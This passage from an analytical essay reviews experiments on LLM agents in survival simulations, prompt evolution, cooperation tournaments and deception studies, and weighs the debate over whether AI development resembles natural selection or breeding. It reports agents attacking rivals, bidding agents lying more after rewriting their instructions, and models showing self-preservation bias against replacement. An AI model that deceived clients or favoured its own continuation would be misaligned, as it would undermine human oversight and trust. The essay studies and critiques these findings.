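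The paper also contradicts itself about Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the results table, the model's attacks stopped when the prompt mentioned a game, but the text describes the reverse.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive. Their results hardly support this, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger models, never attacked.

### A path through poison

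Masumori and Ikegami tested whether language models put survival before an assigned task, which researchers don't seem to have tested in evolved robots. They told agents to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The route was safe in one version but led through poison in the other, where the prompt warned that an agent that stepped on the poison would die soon.

On the safe path, every model obeyed in all six trials except GPT-4o-mini, which obeyed in three. With poison in the way, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed in only two. GPT-4o spent about 11 of its 20 steps hesitating, such as by moving sideways along the edge of the poison. The three models that obeyed every time despite the poison were all among the larger ones.

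This is better evidence of independence than Gaak's trip to the car park, because the experiment has a task, a danger and a control without the danger. But an agent pursuing only the treasure might also have looked for another route, since it couldn't collect the treasure if it died on the way. The fully obedient models advanced about 7 cells on average through the poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, perhaps because the poison killed them before they could go further.

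In a fairer test, the agent would die only after delivering the treasure. If it still refused, concern for the task could no longer explain the refusal. A second control could replace the poison with a trapdoor that ends the attempt but leaves the agent alive.

### Attacks in a survival arena

Claude models did attack in another simulated world. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) ran 22 games in which every agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology holds that performance is best under moderate stress. Agents could gather food, trade, train, rest, move or attack, and each needed a fixed amount of food per turn, called upkeep, to survive.

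In the main series, 16 agents shared a 9-by-9 grid. Two games with an upkeep of 2 had 76 and 85 attacks, and the number fell steadily to 19 at an upkeep of 7. Hungrier agents died sooner and so had fewer turns, so the drop doesn't mean that they were more peaceful. As a share of all actions, attacks stayed between 9.5 and 14.6 per cent and were highest at an upkeep of 5. The number of trades also peaked at that upkeep, at 29, and Pasichnyk presents this peak in trades as the main finding.

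In another game, agents competed for mates. Eight "providers" could propose reproduction to eight "choosers", and upkeep was only 2. No agent attacked another, which Pasichnyk suggests was because they saw no point in attacking potential mates. He concludes that this kind of competition eliminates aggression.

One game can't establish that, especially because the grid was also smaller, the game was shorter, and agents had new options to communicate and reproduce. Any of these changes could have reduced the attacks. A proper control would keep the new grid and all the new actions but make reproduction worthless.

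Games with the same nominal settings also varied widely. Three earlier games with an upkeep of 2 and the same number of food sources, played on an older version of the software, had 10, 22 and 58 attacks. One of them had 37 trades, more than at the supposed peak. Pasichnyk acknowledges that most settings were run only once and that all the games used a single model.

The agents attacked at least once in each of the 21 games without mate competition, including one with no upkeep, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation. The paper says the prompt contained no hints about how to behave, but the prompt's first sentence told the agents they were in a "survival arena", a phrase human readers would associate with fighting.

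### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the test with two starving agents on models from 2026, but several newer experiments resemble it. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small models earned energy by answering exam questions and used it up with every word they generated. One version of the prompt told each model to maximise its own energy, and the other the group's.

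In the main experiment, agents with the selfish goal never donated energy. With the shared goal, donations made up 29 per cent of one agent's actions, and some donors ran out of energy. Hansen and colleagues then added an action that took little energy and sabotaged a job so that it yielded nothing for anyone. One agent used it four times, always under the selfish goal, and the others never did. But sabotage gained the saboteur no energy, whereas GPT-4o could take its victim's, so this is a weak test of whether scarcity leads to attack.

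*Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI* (Donmez, 2026) describes far more dramatic results, which the start-up Emergence AI reported from its simulation. The company ran separate worlds of ten agents with the same roles, tools and starting conditions but different models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents committed no recorded crimes and all survived. Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days, and Grok 4.1 Fast agents committed 183 in about four days before they all died. Both groups averaged roughly 46 crimes a day. GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes and starved within a week.

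Unlike Masumori and Ikegami's agents, these had an explicit goal to survive, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. Their rules also prohibited the crimes. The reports describe only one world per model, so it is unclear how much a second run would differ. Even Claude agents turned to theft and coercion when they shared a world with other models, which suggests that an agent's behaviour depends on the agents around it as well as its training.

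### Why this is not evolution

None of these experiments shows natural selection making agents aggressive. Selection requires differences that agents pass on to their offspring. When one of Masumori and Ikegami's agents reproduced, the offspring ran on the same model, so it had no inherited tendency to attack more or less than its parent. In Pasichnyk's mating game, offspring inherited strength and other attributes with small changes, but only three were born, and the same Claude model controlled them all.

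*TerraLingua* (2026) simulated language-model agents that had limited lifespans, could reproduce and had to find food. The paper also points out that, with frozen weights, any growing complexity has to come from the shared environment, such as texts that agents leave for others. The agents developed cooperative norms. Selection could act on language-model agents if someone copied the successful ones with variations, as some other experiments do.

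Deaths alone can also make a population more aggressive on average, if the peaceful agents starve first. But the GPT-4o agents that attacked had no aggressive ancestors in the simulation, and GPT-4.1 agents faced the same hunger without attacking. Scarcity wasn't enough to produce aggression, and the difference came from something about the models or their prompts.

### Human text, later training or wording

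Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human text. People often write about hunger, danger and rivalry, so a model that learns to predict their writing also learns how people and fictional characters act when they are desperate. The phrase "no hard feelings", from the agent that apologised for killing, sounds more like film dialogue than the output of a robot bred to hunt. Natural selection could still have an indirect role, since it shaped the people who wrote the text.

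Training on human text can explain why a model knows how to attack for food, but it explains the differences between models poorly. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same company, and both learned from enormous amounts of human writing. That writing is also full of sharing and self-sacrifice, which Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour resembled more closely.

Companies also train their models further, to follow instructions and behave acceptably, and this later training may determine which learned patterns appear in their behaviour. It could suppress attacks or teach a model to argue for its own usefulness. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge the same replacement decision in two roles, once as the system facing replacement and once as the candidate to replace it. Most instruction-trained models showed a self-preservation bias in more than 40 per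 cent of cases. The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than 2 per cent better. However, a model might argue for whichever role it is given, as a debater would, so the result doesn't show whether it values its own survival.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) links misbehaviour under threat of dismissal to the model's self-preservation characteristic. If this is right, the prompt alone doesn't explain the behaviour. But the characteristic could come from human text, later training or both.

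The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five language-model agents shared a fishery that couldn't always feed them all. How readily they sacrificed others or themselves depended on scarcity and on one framing sentence in the prompt. They also wrote laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but then voted against those laws.

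Masumori and Ikegami argue that because GPT-4o attacked less when told it was in a game, its earlier attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. Yet the agent would run out of energy just as fast in the game, so an instinct to keep going should have had the same effect there. It seems more likely that the added sentence about the game led GPT-4o to respond as if it were in a different kind of story. Masumori and Ikegami also replaced "attack and kill" with milder phrases and found similar behaviour, so the word "kill" probably did not cause the attacks.

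Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate self-preservation in AI systems as "weakly plausible" in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. They note that most warning signs come from artificial settings and may not carry over to real use.

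The three explanations are compatible. Models probably learn the behaviour from human text, later training makes it more or less likely, and the prompt triggers it. Researchers could measure each part by testing one model before and after its later training, with hundreds of trials and dozens of paraphrases of the same scene. Later training matters little if attack rates barely change after it. If the rates vary more between paraphrases than between models, a single attack rate for a model means very little.

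## Selection among language-model agents

Selection can act on language-model agents if they inherit something that varies, and an experimenter can arrange this without changing the model. Agents usually work from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before any task, and agents with the same model but different prompts can behave very differently. If the experimenter copies the prompts of successful agents with small changes and discards the rest, the prompts evolve. Agents can also inherit a written strategy or advice from earlier agents.

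### Advice from the survivors

In an early experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played a game in which one agent, the donor, decides how much of its money to give to another, who receives double the amount. All the agents gain if everyone gives, but each donor keeps more by giving nothing. Donors could see how generous their partner had recently been. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Each model had five runs of ten generations.

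The outcome depended on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average wealth rose over the generations, though cooperation rose sharply in only three of the five runs. With GPT-4o, average wealth fell in all five runs. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs improved and then collapsed. When donors could also pay to punish another agent by reducing its wealth, the Claude agents did better. The Gemini agents did worse, because they punished in 14 per cent of their encounters.

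Selection may not have caused these changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Claude may have raised donations and GPT-4o may have lowered them whenever they rewrote a strategy, regardless of which agents had survived. Vallinder and Hughes raised this possibility but did not test it.

### A market that charges for words

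Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran an experiment that includes a control for this problem. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Only their system prompts differed. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. The two markets differed in what they charged for:

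- **Accuracy market:** a wrong answer cost 500 units, and words were free.
- **Token market:** each token of output cost 1 unit, and wrong answers were free. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors, asked Claude to rewrite its prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a new agent. Each run lasted 25 rounds, with ten runs per condition. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the payment rule or how they had done. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either, so no agent could have planned to exploit it.

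Agents lost about the same amount in both markets at first. They got 37 per cent of the first round's answers right, so in the accuracy market they lost an average of (0.63 × 500) − 100 = 215 units each. In the token market they used an average of 309 tokens each and lost 209 units. At that rate, an average agent in either market would go bankrupt in round 5.

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
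|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The evolved prompts are in English, so anyone can read what changed. Prompts from the accuracy market contain advice such as "Double-check your calculations". Those from the token market include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although the market neither rewarded nor penalized it. The model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. It was nearly as high without selection (0.78), so the link came from the model, not the market. Accuracy fell because it was correlated with token use, much as selecting fast robots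 can change how often they collide.

The average agent in the token market used 160 tokens in the last round and lost 60 units, so selection still favored shorter answers when the experiment ended.

### How much of this was selection

In the condition without selection, there was no money. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, this rise is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it is large enough to suggest that Claude tends to rewrite prompts in a way that encourages agents to show their working.

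If Claude's rewriting itself raised accuracy, selection explains less of the accuracy market's result, which was 27 points above the control, and more of the token market's, which was 57 points below it. But the control probably overstates the effect of rewriting in the accuracy market. That market replaced only about 19 agents per run, compared with 48 in the control, so Claude rewrote far fewer prompts. Both markets still ended with significantly different accuracy from the control, which is good evidence that selection changed the populations.

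Pilgrim and colleagues compare the behaviour of the cheap, useless agents with selfish behaviour as Hendrycks describes it. But these agents couldn't harm each other. They never met, and each earned its 100 units whatever the others did, so none gained from a rival's bankruptcy. Any loss would have fallen on the customer paying for wrong answers, whom the simulation didn't include. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that bad agents are less likely to succeed where somebody checks the work.

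### Prisoner's dilemma tournaments

To test whether ruthless strategies spread, researchers need a game in which agents can gain at each other's expense. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, but over many rounds a player can answer defection with defection, which makes cooperation worthwhile.

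Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for matches of 1,000 rounds. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which GPT-4o turned into code. The researchers then let the three attitudes compete in a Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations:

1. Start with 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes.
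2. Let every player play every other, drawing a strategy at random from the 25 for its attitude before each match.
3. Pick one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its total points.
4. Put the copy in the place of a player picked at random.
5. Repeat until all 12 players have the same attitude.

The strategies never change, and an attitude that dies out can't return. If attitude didn't affect points, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, so with four aggressive players out of 12, aggression would take over in about a third of the runs.

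With the plainest wording of the request, aggressive players won 14 per cent of runs with GPT-4o's strategies and 4 per cent with Claude's. When eight of the 12 players were aggressive at the start, they won 66 per cent with GPT-4o's strategies and 36 per cent with Claude's.

The head-to-head scores explain GPT-4o's results. Its aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 points per round against each other and a little over 2 against the rest. Cooperative and neutral strategies averaged 1.55 against aggressive ones but about 3 among themselves. In a population with four players of each attitude, an aggressive player averages 2.08 points and the others 2.47. With eight aggressive players, all three attitudes average 1.94, so selection favours none of them, and the 66 per cent is almost exactly the starting share. With more than eight, aggressive players have the advantage. Unlike hawks in the hawk–dove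 game, which do best when they are rare, aggressive players here do best when they are already common, because the cooperative players then have few partners left to cooperate with.

### Newer models in the same tournament

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the tournament with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. The table shows how often aggressive players took over. Each range covers three ways of asking for a strategy: a plain description of the game, a version in which the model criticised and rewrote its first attempt, and a story about a situation such as a trade negotiation. In the "with errors" columns, each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping to its opposite.

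| Model | Equal start | Equal start, with errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23% | 24–29% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24% | 20–40% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27% | 31–36% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12% | 14–31% | 22–46% | 52–66% |
| Expected without selection | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

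Without errors, aggressive players won less often than chance in every case, even when they started as the majority, so the cooperative bias seen in 2025 persists in these models. With the plain request, Claude Sonnet 4.6's result was almost the same as its predecessor's (2 per cent compared with 4), and GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies did worse than GPT-4o's (2 per cent compared with 14). They averaged about 1.1 points per round against cooperative opponents, who retaliated, while cooperative strategies averaged 3 with each other.

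Errors helped the aggressive players in every case. Willis and colleagues, who saw the same tendency in 2025, suggest that errors disguise aggression, because it is less clear when to retaliate if any defection might be an accident. Even so, aggressive players did clearly better than chance only with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The Moran process copies the attitude that the researchers asked for, whatever the resulting code does, so an "aggressive" strategy can win without being ruthless. When models criticised and rewrote their strategies, the aggressive ones generally earned more relative to the cooperative ones. With GPT-4o, this was because the aggressive strategies had started to cooperate more. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated in 41 per cent of rounds even against each other.

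The differences between companies are also uncertain. A model from the same company translated each model's strategies into code only once, so some strategies may have failed because of how they were coded. Zúñiga Bolívar also notes that the two Google models differ considerably from each other.

### Larger groups

A player can retaliate against a specific defector in a two-player match, but not in a large anonymous group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that ran a strategy written by one of three models. The models had written some strategies to serve the group ("collective") and others to serve the user ("selfish"). The assistants played in groups of 4 or 64 and saw only how many members had cooperated in the previous round.

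After a few games, each user looked at another user at random and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, with rare random changes, and the team repeated it 100 times for each game and group size. Welfare in the table is the group's total payoff on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 100 (best possible).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
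|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |
| Sharing a resource that regrows | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |

Selfish strategies dominated all three games in large groups, and welfare collapsed. Willis and colleagues think cooperation partly survived in small groups because some groups, by chance, contained only collective users, who earned more than users in other groups.

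The payoffs also changed with group size, at least in the first game, where a fund doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the group. In a group of four, a player that pays in 1 unit gets half a unit back. In a group of 64, it gets back 2/64, or about 0.03, and loses nearly the whole unit. If everyone contributed, each player would still end up with 2 units instead of 1, but a player in the larger group gains almost twice as much by not contributing. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the groups' make-up.

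These results seem to contradict the cooperative bias in the tournaments, and Zúñiga Bolívar asks whether the copying rule or the population size explains the difference. The number of agents in each game probably explains much of it. Willis and colleagues found that selfishness became much more common when they increased the group size from 4 to 64 while keeping the same copying rule and 512 users. On this evidence, selection favours ruthless strategies when the harm falls on many others and nobody can retaliate against the culprit alone, but it usually favours cooperation when the same two agents meet repeatedly and make few mistakes.

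### Programs that read each other

Agents might not need to retaliate if they could inspect each other's plans in advance. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents submitted programs that could read the opponent's code before making a move. All the agents used the model Kimi K2, but they had different goals. One type maximised its points without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, a second could deceive wherever it helped, and a third simply maximised its points.

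The researchers measured how well each type did against each of the others, then calculated what selection would do using replicator dynamics. In this model, each type's share of the population changes at the rate

share × (the type's average payoff − the population's average payoff)

A type's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, fully cooperative and fully deceptive populations were both stable, so the starting mix decided the outcome. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of its colour. In this game, the plain maximisers displaced both other types from every starting mix.

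Being allowed to deceive therefore gave agents no advantage in the Coin Game. The deceptive agents tried to exploit others more often and were the main users of feints, code that seemed designed to mislead its reader, but they did not gain a large lead over their opponents in either game. This study did not evolve a population either, and its forecast assumes that the payoffs from ten runs stay the same as the mix of agents changes. Real agents might write different programs once most of their opponents were deceptive.

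### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Competition can also change agents when nobody removes the losers or copies the winners. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) set up 50 situations in which two agents bid for a client's contract. Each agent had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played both the client, which chose a winner based only on the bidders' public statements, and an auditor, which compared those statements with the profiles.

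After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. In the version that allowed deception, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview won 12 per cent of its bids before rewriting and 56 per cent afterwards. Its false claims also became more frequent.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Their experiment can't show this because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and successful agents left no copies, so there was no population for an alternative to spread through.

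The six models misstated their abilities even before any rewriting. With no mention of deception in their instructions, they made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions with a single round of bids. They then learned to lie more successfully. The payoffs made lying easy, because the client couldn't check claims and the winner faced no penalty for a false one. The agents might have learned to behave differently if the client had asked for proof or refused to pay for work the winner couldn't do.

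### Training for approval

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), competition changed the models themselves. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated readers picked the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. A second method also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

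Selection here acts on messages, and training passes the result to a single model. The trained models usually beat their untrained versions by a few percentage points, but harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose by 188.6 per cent, but only from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. With the same method, disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent, although readers preferred the trained model's posts in both cases. So a preference for falsehood among readers can't be the whole explanation.

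After the simpler kind of training, Qwen's sales pitches were hardly more popular than before, gaining 0.08 percentage points, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent. Training a model on its own writing may make it less careful, whichever messages the readers choose. These figures compare trained models with untrained ones, so they can't separate the effect of training itself from the effect of the readers' choices. Training on messages picked at random would separate them, in the same way as Pilgrim and colleagues' condition without selection.

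### What a few rounds can show

Robot experiments often run for hundreds of generations, but the token market replaced only about 48 agents per run, so its population of 20 turned over between two and three times. The accuracy market's population turned over about once. Large changes were still possible because a language model, Claude, rewrote the prompts. A random change to a robot's genome usually does nothing or makes the robot worse, whereas Claude nearly always writes a usable prompt, and one added phrase can change everything the agent does. Prompts could therefore evolve quickly outside the laboratory if users copied whichever ones made money.

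But fast early change doesn't mean that change will continue. A prompt can only bring out behaviour that the model is capable of, and Claude could show its working or leave it out from the first round. Once the prompts reach the extreme, further selection has little left to change. The experiment also used only one kind of task, which Pilgrim and colleagues chose because they knew that showing working goes with accuracy. They had also adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction in a pilot.

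In small populations, luck also affects which traits spread. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Any quirk of that founder's prompt could have spread this way, even if it had nothing to do with token use. Luck doesn't explain the fall in accuracy, because every run in the token market ended with lower accuracy than every run in the accuracy market. A trait that appeared in only one or two runs would be much weaker evidence of selection.

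It is also unclear whether other models would respond as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, since the three models in the donor game behaved so differently.

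## Whether AI development resembles natural selection or breeding

When Pilgrim and colleagues evolved prompts in their simulated market, they decided what agents earned and which ones to copy. Nobody makes these decisions for the AI industry as a whole. Companies build on their earlier models and imitate their competitors, customers choose between products, and hobbyists modify any model they can download. People who expect this process to produce dangerous machines compare it to natural selection, while their critics compare it to dog breeding.

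### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, made the best-known case for the danger in 2023. In later lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) summarises the argument in three steps: natural selection produces selfish behaviour, natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, and so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies.

As its second step, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* checks AI against Lewontin's three conditions. It predicts variation because companies, armies and individuals want different things and will adapt agents to their own purposes. Heredity requires only that new systems resemble old ones. Developers often modify an existing model, and even when they train one from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments. Finally, people will copy some systems more than others. A system will spread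 more if it is useful, but also if it merely seems useful or is hard to switch off.

To see how the last of these could work, suppose companies run equal numbers of two kinds of agent, one easy to remove and one tied into so many daily operations that removing it is a nuisance. Each year they drop 20 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second, without buying new ones. After five years, 64 per cent of the remaining agents are of the second kind, even though no agent tried to preserve itself and no company wanted agents that are hard to remove.

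For the first step, Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agents never to break the law and another telling its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they do better whenever breaking the law is profitable and goes unnoticed. Other companies then copy them. He adds that millions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime.

He also doubts that kinship will protect people. AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures*, from his textbook, restates his argument that organisms may help relatives with similar genes, but that selection at the level of information, which he considers the relevant level for AI, has no similar mechanism. Hamilton's rule suggests a somewhat different worry. Because copies of one model are like clones, selection could favour copies that help each other, as it did with the robots, without favouring any that help people.

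Hendrycks's argument is weakest where it moves from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness, because the trait that gets a system copied could equally be honesty or a low price. He partly addresses this by defining selfishness so broadly that it includes an AI leaving people jobless by automating their work. By that definition, an honest, obedient assistant that replaced a clerk would have behaved selfishly. His frightening conclusion depends on a narrower kind of selfishness, such as deceiving people or resisting being switched off, and he has to show that such behavior makes people more likely to copy a system.

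Much of his support for that comes from imagined scenarios, but he also has a historical argument. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Neural networks later replaced such programs because they were more capable, even though their makers don't fully understand them. This is good evidence that competition can make developers give up transparency, but it doesn't show that the newer systems were any more likely to protect themselves.

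### More and less Darwinian evolution

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in a 2025 journal paper, also called *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but call these a minimal definition of natural selection. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", which has several dimensions and ranges from textbook cases of natural selection to marginal ones. The table shows the dimensions on which Boudry and Friederich expect AI to differ most from the textbook case.

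| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Probably in large part deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Selection | Blind | By people who can foresee some of the results |

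The first row matters because evolution requires variation as well as copying. Most computer viruses, for instance, copy themselves but have no source of variation. Hendrycks doesn't say whether variation in AI will come mainly from copying errors or from design.

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by this standard AI is domesticated. People decided to build GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Dog breeding also meets all of Lewontin's conditions, but many breeds have become meek and obedient because breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing.

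They admit that breeders have also produced fighting dogs and that an army could breed AI systems to kill. "Domesticated" therefore means only that people control reproduction, not that the result is safe.

Their contrast between blind nature and foresighted breeders doesn't cover many cases in between, though they mention them. Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best and so change the breed without planning to. Much of the AI market probably works this way. If users keep choosing the assistant that agrees with them, companies will make more agreeable assistants, even if no user wanted flattery to spread.

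### Can developers afford to breed for safety?

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding in an appendix, where he argues that competition limits what developers can choose. A company that selects against selfish traits may end up with agents that sell less well, while its competitors keep building selfish ones. Once people depend on an agent, it may also be too late to change it. He therefore sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and thinks we can call it natural selection when a developer selects whatever keeps the company competitive.

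Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards. But they concede that AI has too many uses for regulators to list all the ways it might fail, and that engineers understand neural networks much less well than aircraft.

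The airline example works because a crash is public, kills customers and costs the airline a lot of money. An AI developer has a similar reason to avoid harm that customers notice and courts punish, but less reason to avoid harm that stays hidden or affects people who aren't its customers. In one version of Pilgrim and colleagues' market, agents lost nothing by giving wrong answers, and accuracy collapsed. Hendrycks is right that people don't always get the traits they would choose. But the examples support Boudry and Friederich's view that the result depends on what competition rewards.

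A system might also fool its breeders. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI that understood the selection criteria could hide its motives, but they call this argument nearly circular because only an already selfish AI would want to hide them. The organisms that played dead in Ofria's test are a counterexample, since they evolved to hide a trait without having any motives.

### Breeders and ecosystems

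In an April 2026 *PNAS* paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call AI "evolvable" if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment and no one controls selection.

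People already breed programs as well as prompts. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a system called AutoML-Zero evolved short programs that rediscovered basic ideas of machine learning. Ray's Tierra is an ecosystem, though a sealed one.

Boudry's critical commentary in the same journal, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026), is condensed from his longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In the essay, he accepts the distinction, which closely matches his own, but denies that current research is moving from one scenario to the other.

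The two sides disagree, for example, about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues see as moving closer to an ecosystem. It keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model produce a new version, and tests whether that version does something useful. This process can also make the programs better at improving themselves. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which are fixing software bugs and solving coding problems. He is right that this is still breeding, because a program that improves its own code still leaves descendants only if it does well on a score that someone else wrote, as was true of Floreano and Keller's robots in their maze.

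Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with animals mainly because farmers select for traits such as milk or fur, which hardly affect their ability to control the animal. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what gives people control over animals. Boudry answers that chess computers have improved for decades and now far outplay any human, yet are no harder to control. This shows that skill in a narrow task doesn't bring a drive to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about systems that can write code and use the internet.

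Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about models that anyone can download and modify. They think copying by so many users looks more like ecology than breeding, and they warn that some users will select for virality, evasion of filters or the ability to attack. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of farmers who shaped medieval crops. The farmers' tastes differed, so he expects many kinds of AI rather than one selfish kind. This is plausible where users want different things, but less so if nearly all of them can profit from the same trait, such as holding people's attention.

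### What testing can miss

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that even breeding can go wrong because, as systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour and can miss rare catastrophic failures. Basic statistics support this concern. A system that passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence), which would mean about 3,000 failures over a million similar tasks.

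In another essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders have always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. He grants that this carries some risk. The risk is probably greater with software, because a flaw in a model is repeated in every copy, while a breeder who misjudges a puppy has only one bad dog.

Müller and colleagues also worry that deception gives AI leverage over people. Boudry thinks this deception is only apparent. He argues that language models continue stories, so they write deceptive text in situations where a person might deceive. Real deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, but he says that how well a released model deceives people has no effect on its future copies.

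This fits badly with another of Boudry's arguments. In the earlier essay, he wrote that companies retrain models that appear deceptive and select against this behaviour in later versions. He took this as a sign that domestication works. But companies can act only on deception they notice. If they keep models whose deception they miss, successful deception does affect what later versions inherit. Nobody has shown that this effect is large, but he can't rule it out by definition.

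On policy, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that bans do harm too, citing children who went blind because opposition to genetically modified crops kept vitamin-enriched rice from them. How much precaution is sensible depends on how likely the danger is, which neither side estimates.

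### The three conditions today

The debate is easier to judge if one asks, for each thing that multiplies, who copies it, what it passes on, and what decides whether it lasts. In the table, an adapter is a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour, and a merge combines two or more models.

| What multiplies | Who copies it | What it passes on | What decides whether it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
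| A company's models | The company | Designs, data, sometimes weights | Tests, sales, costs and rules |
| Modified public models | Anyone who downloads them | Weights, adapters, merges | What users want |
| Agents' prompts, memories and tools | Developers, users, sometimes agents | Text and code | Usually how well the agent does its job |
| Self-copying AI, if released | The system itself | Its own files | Finding computers and avoiding removal |

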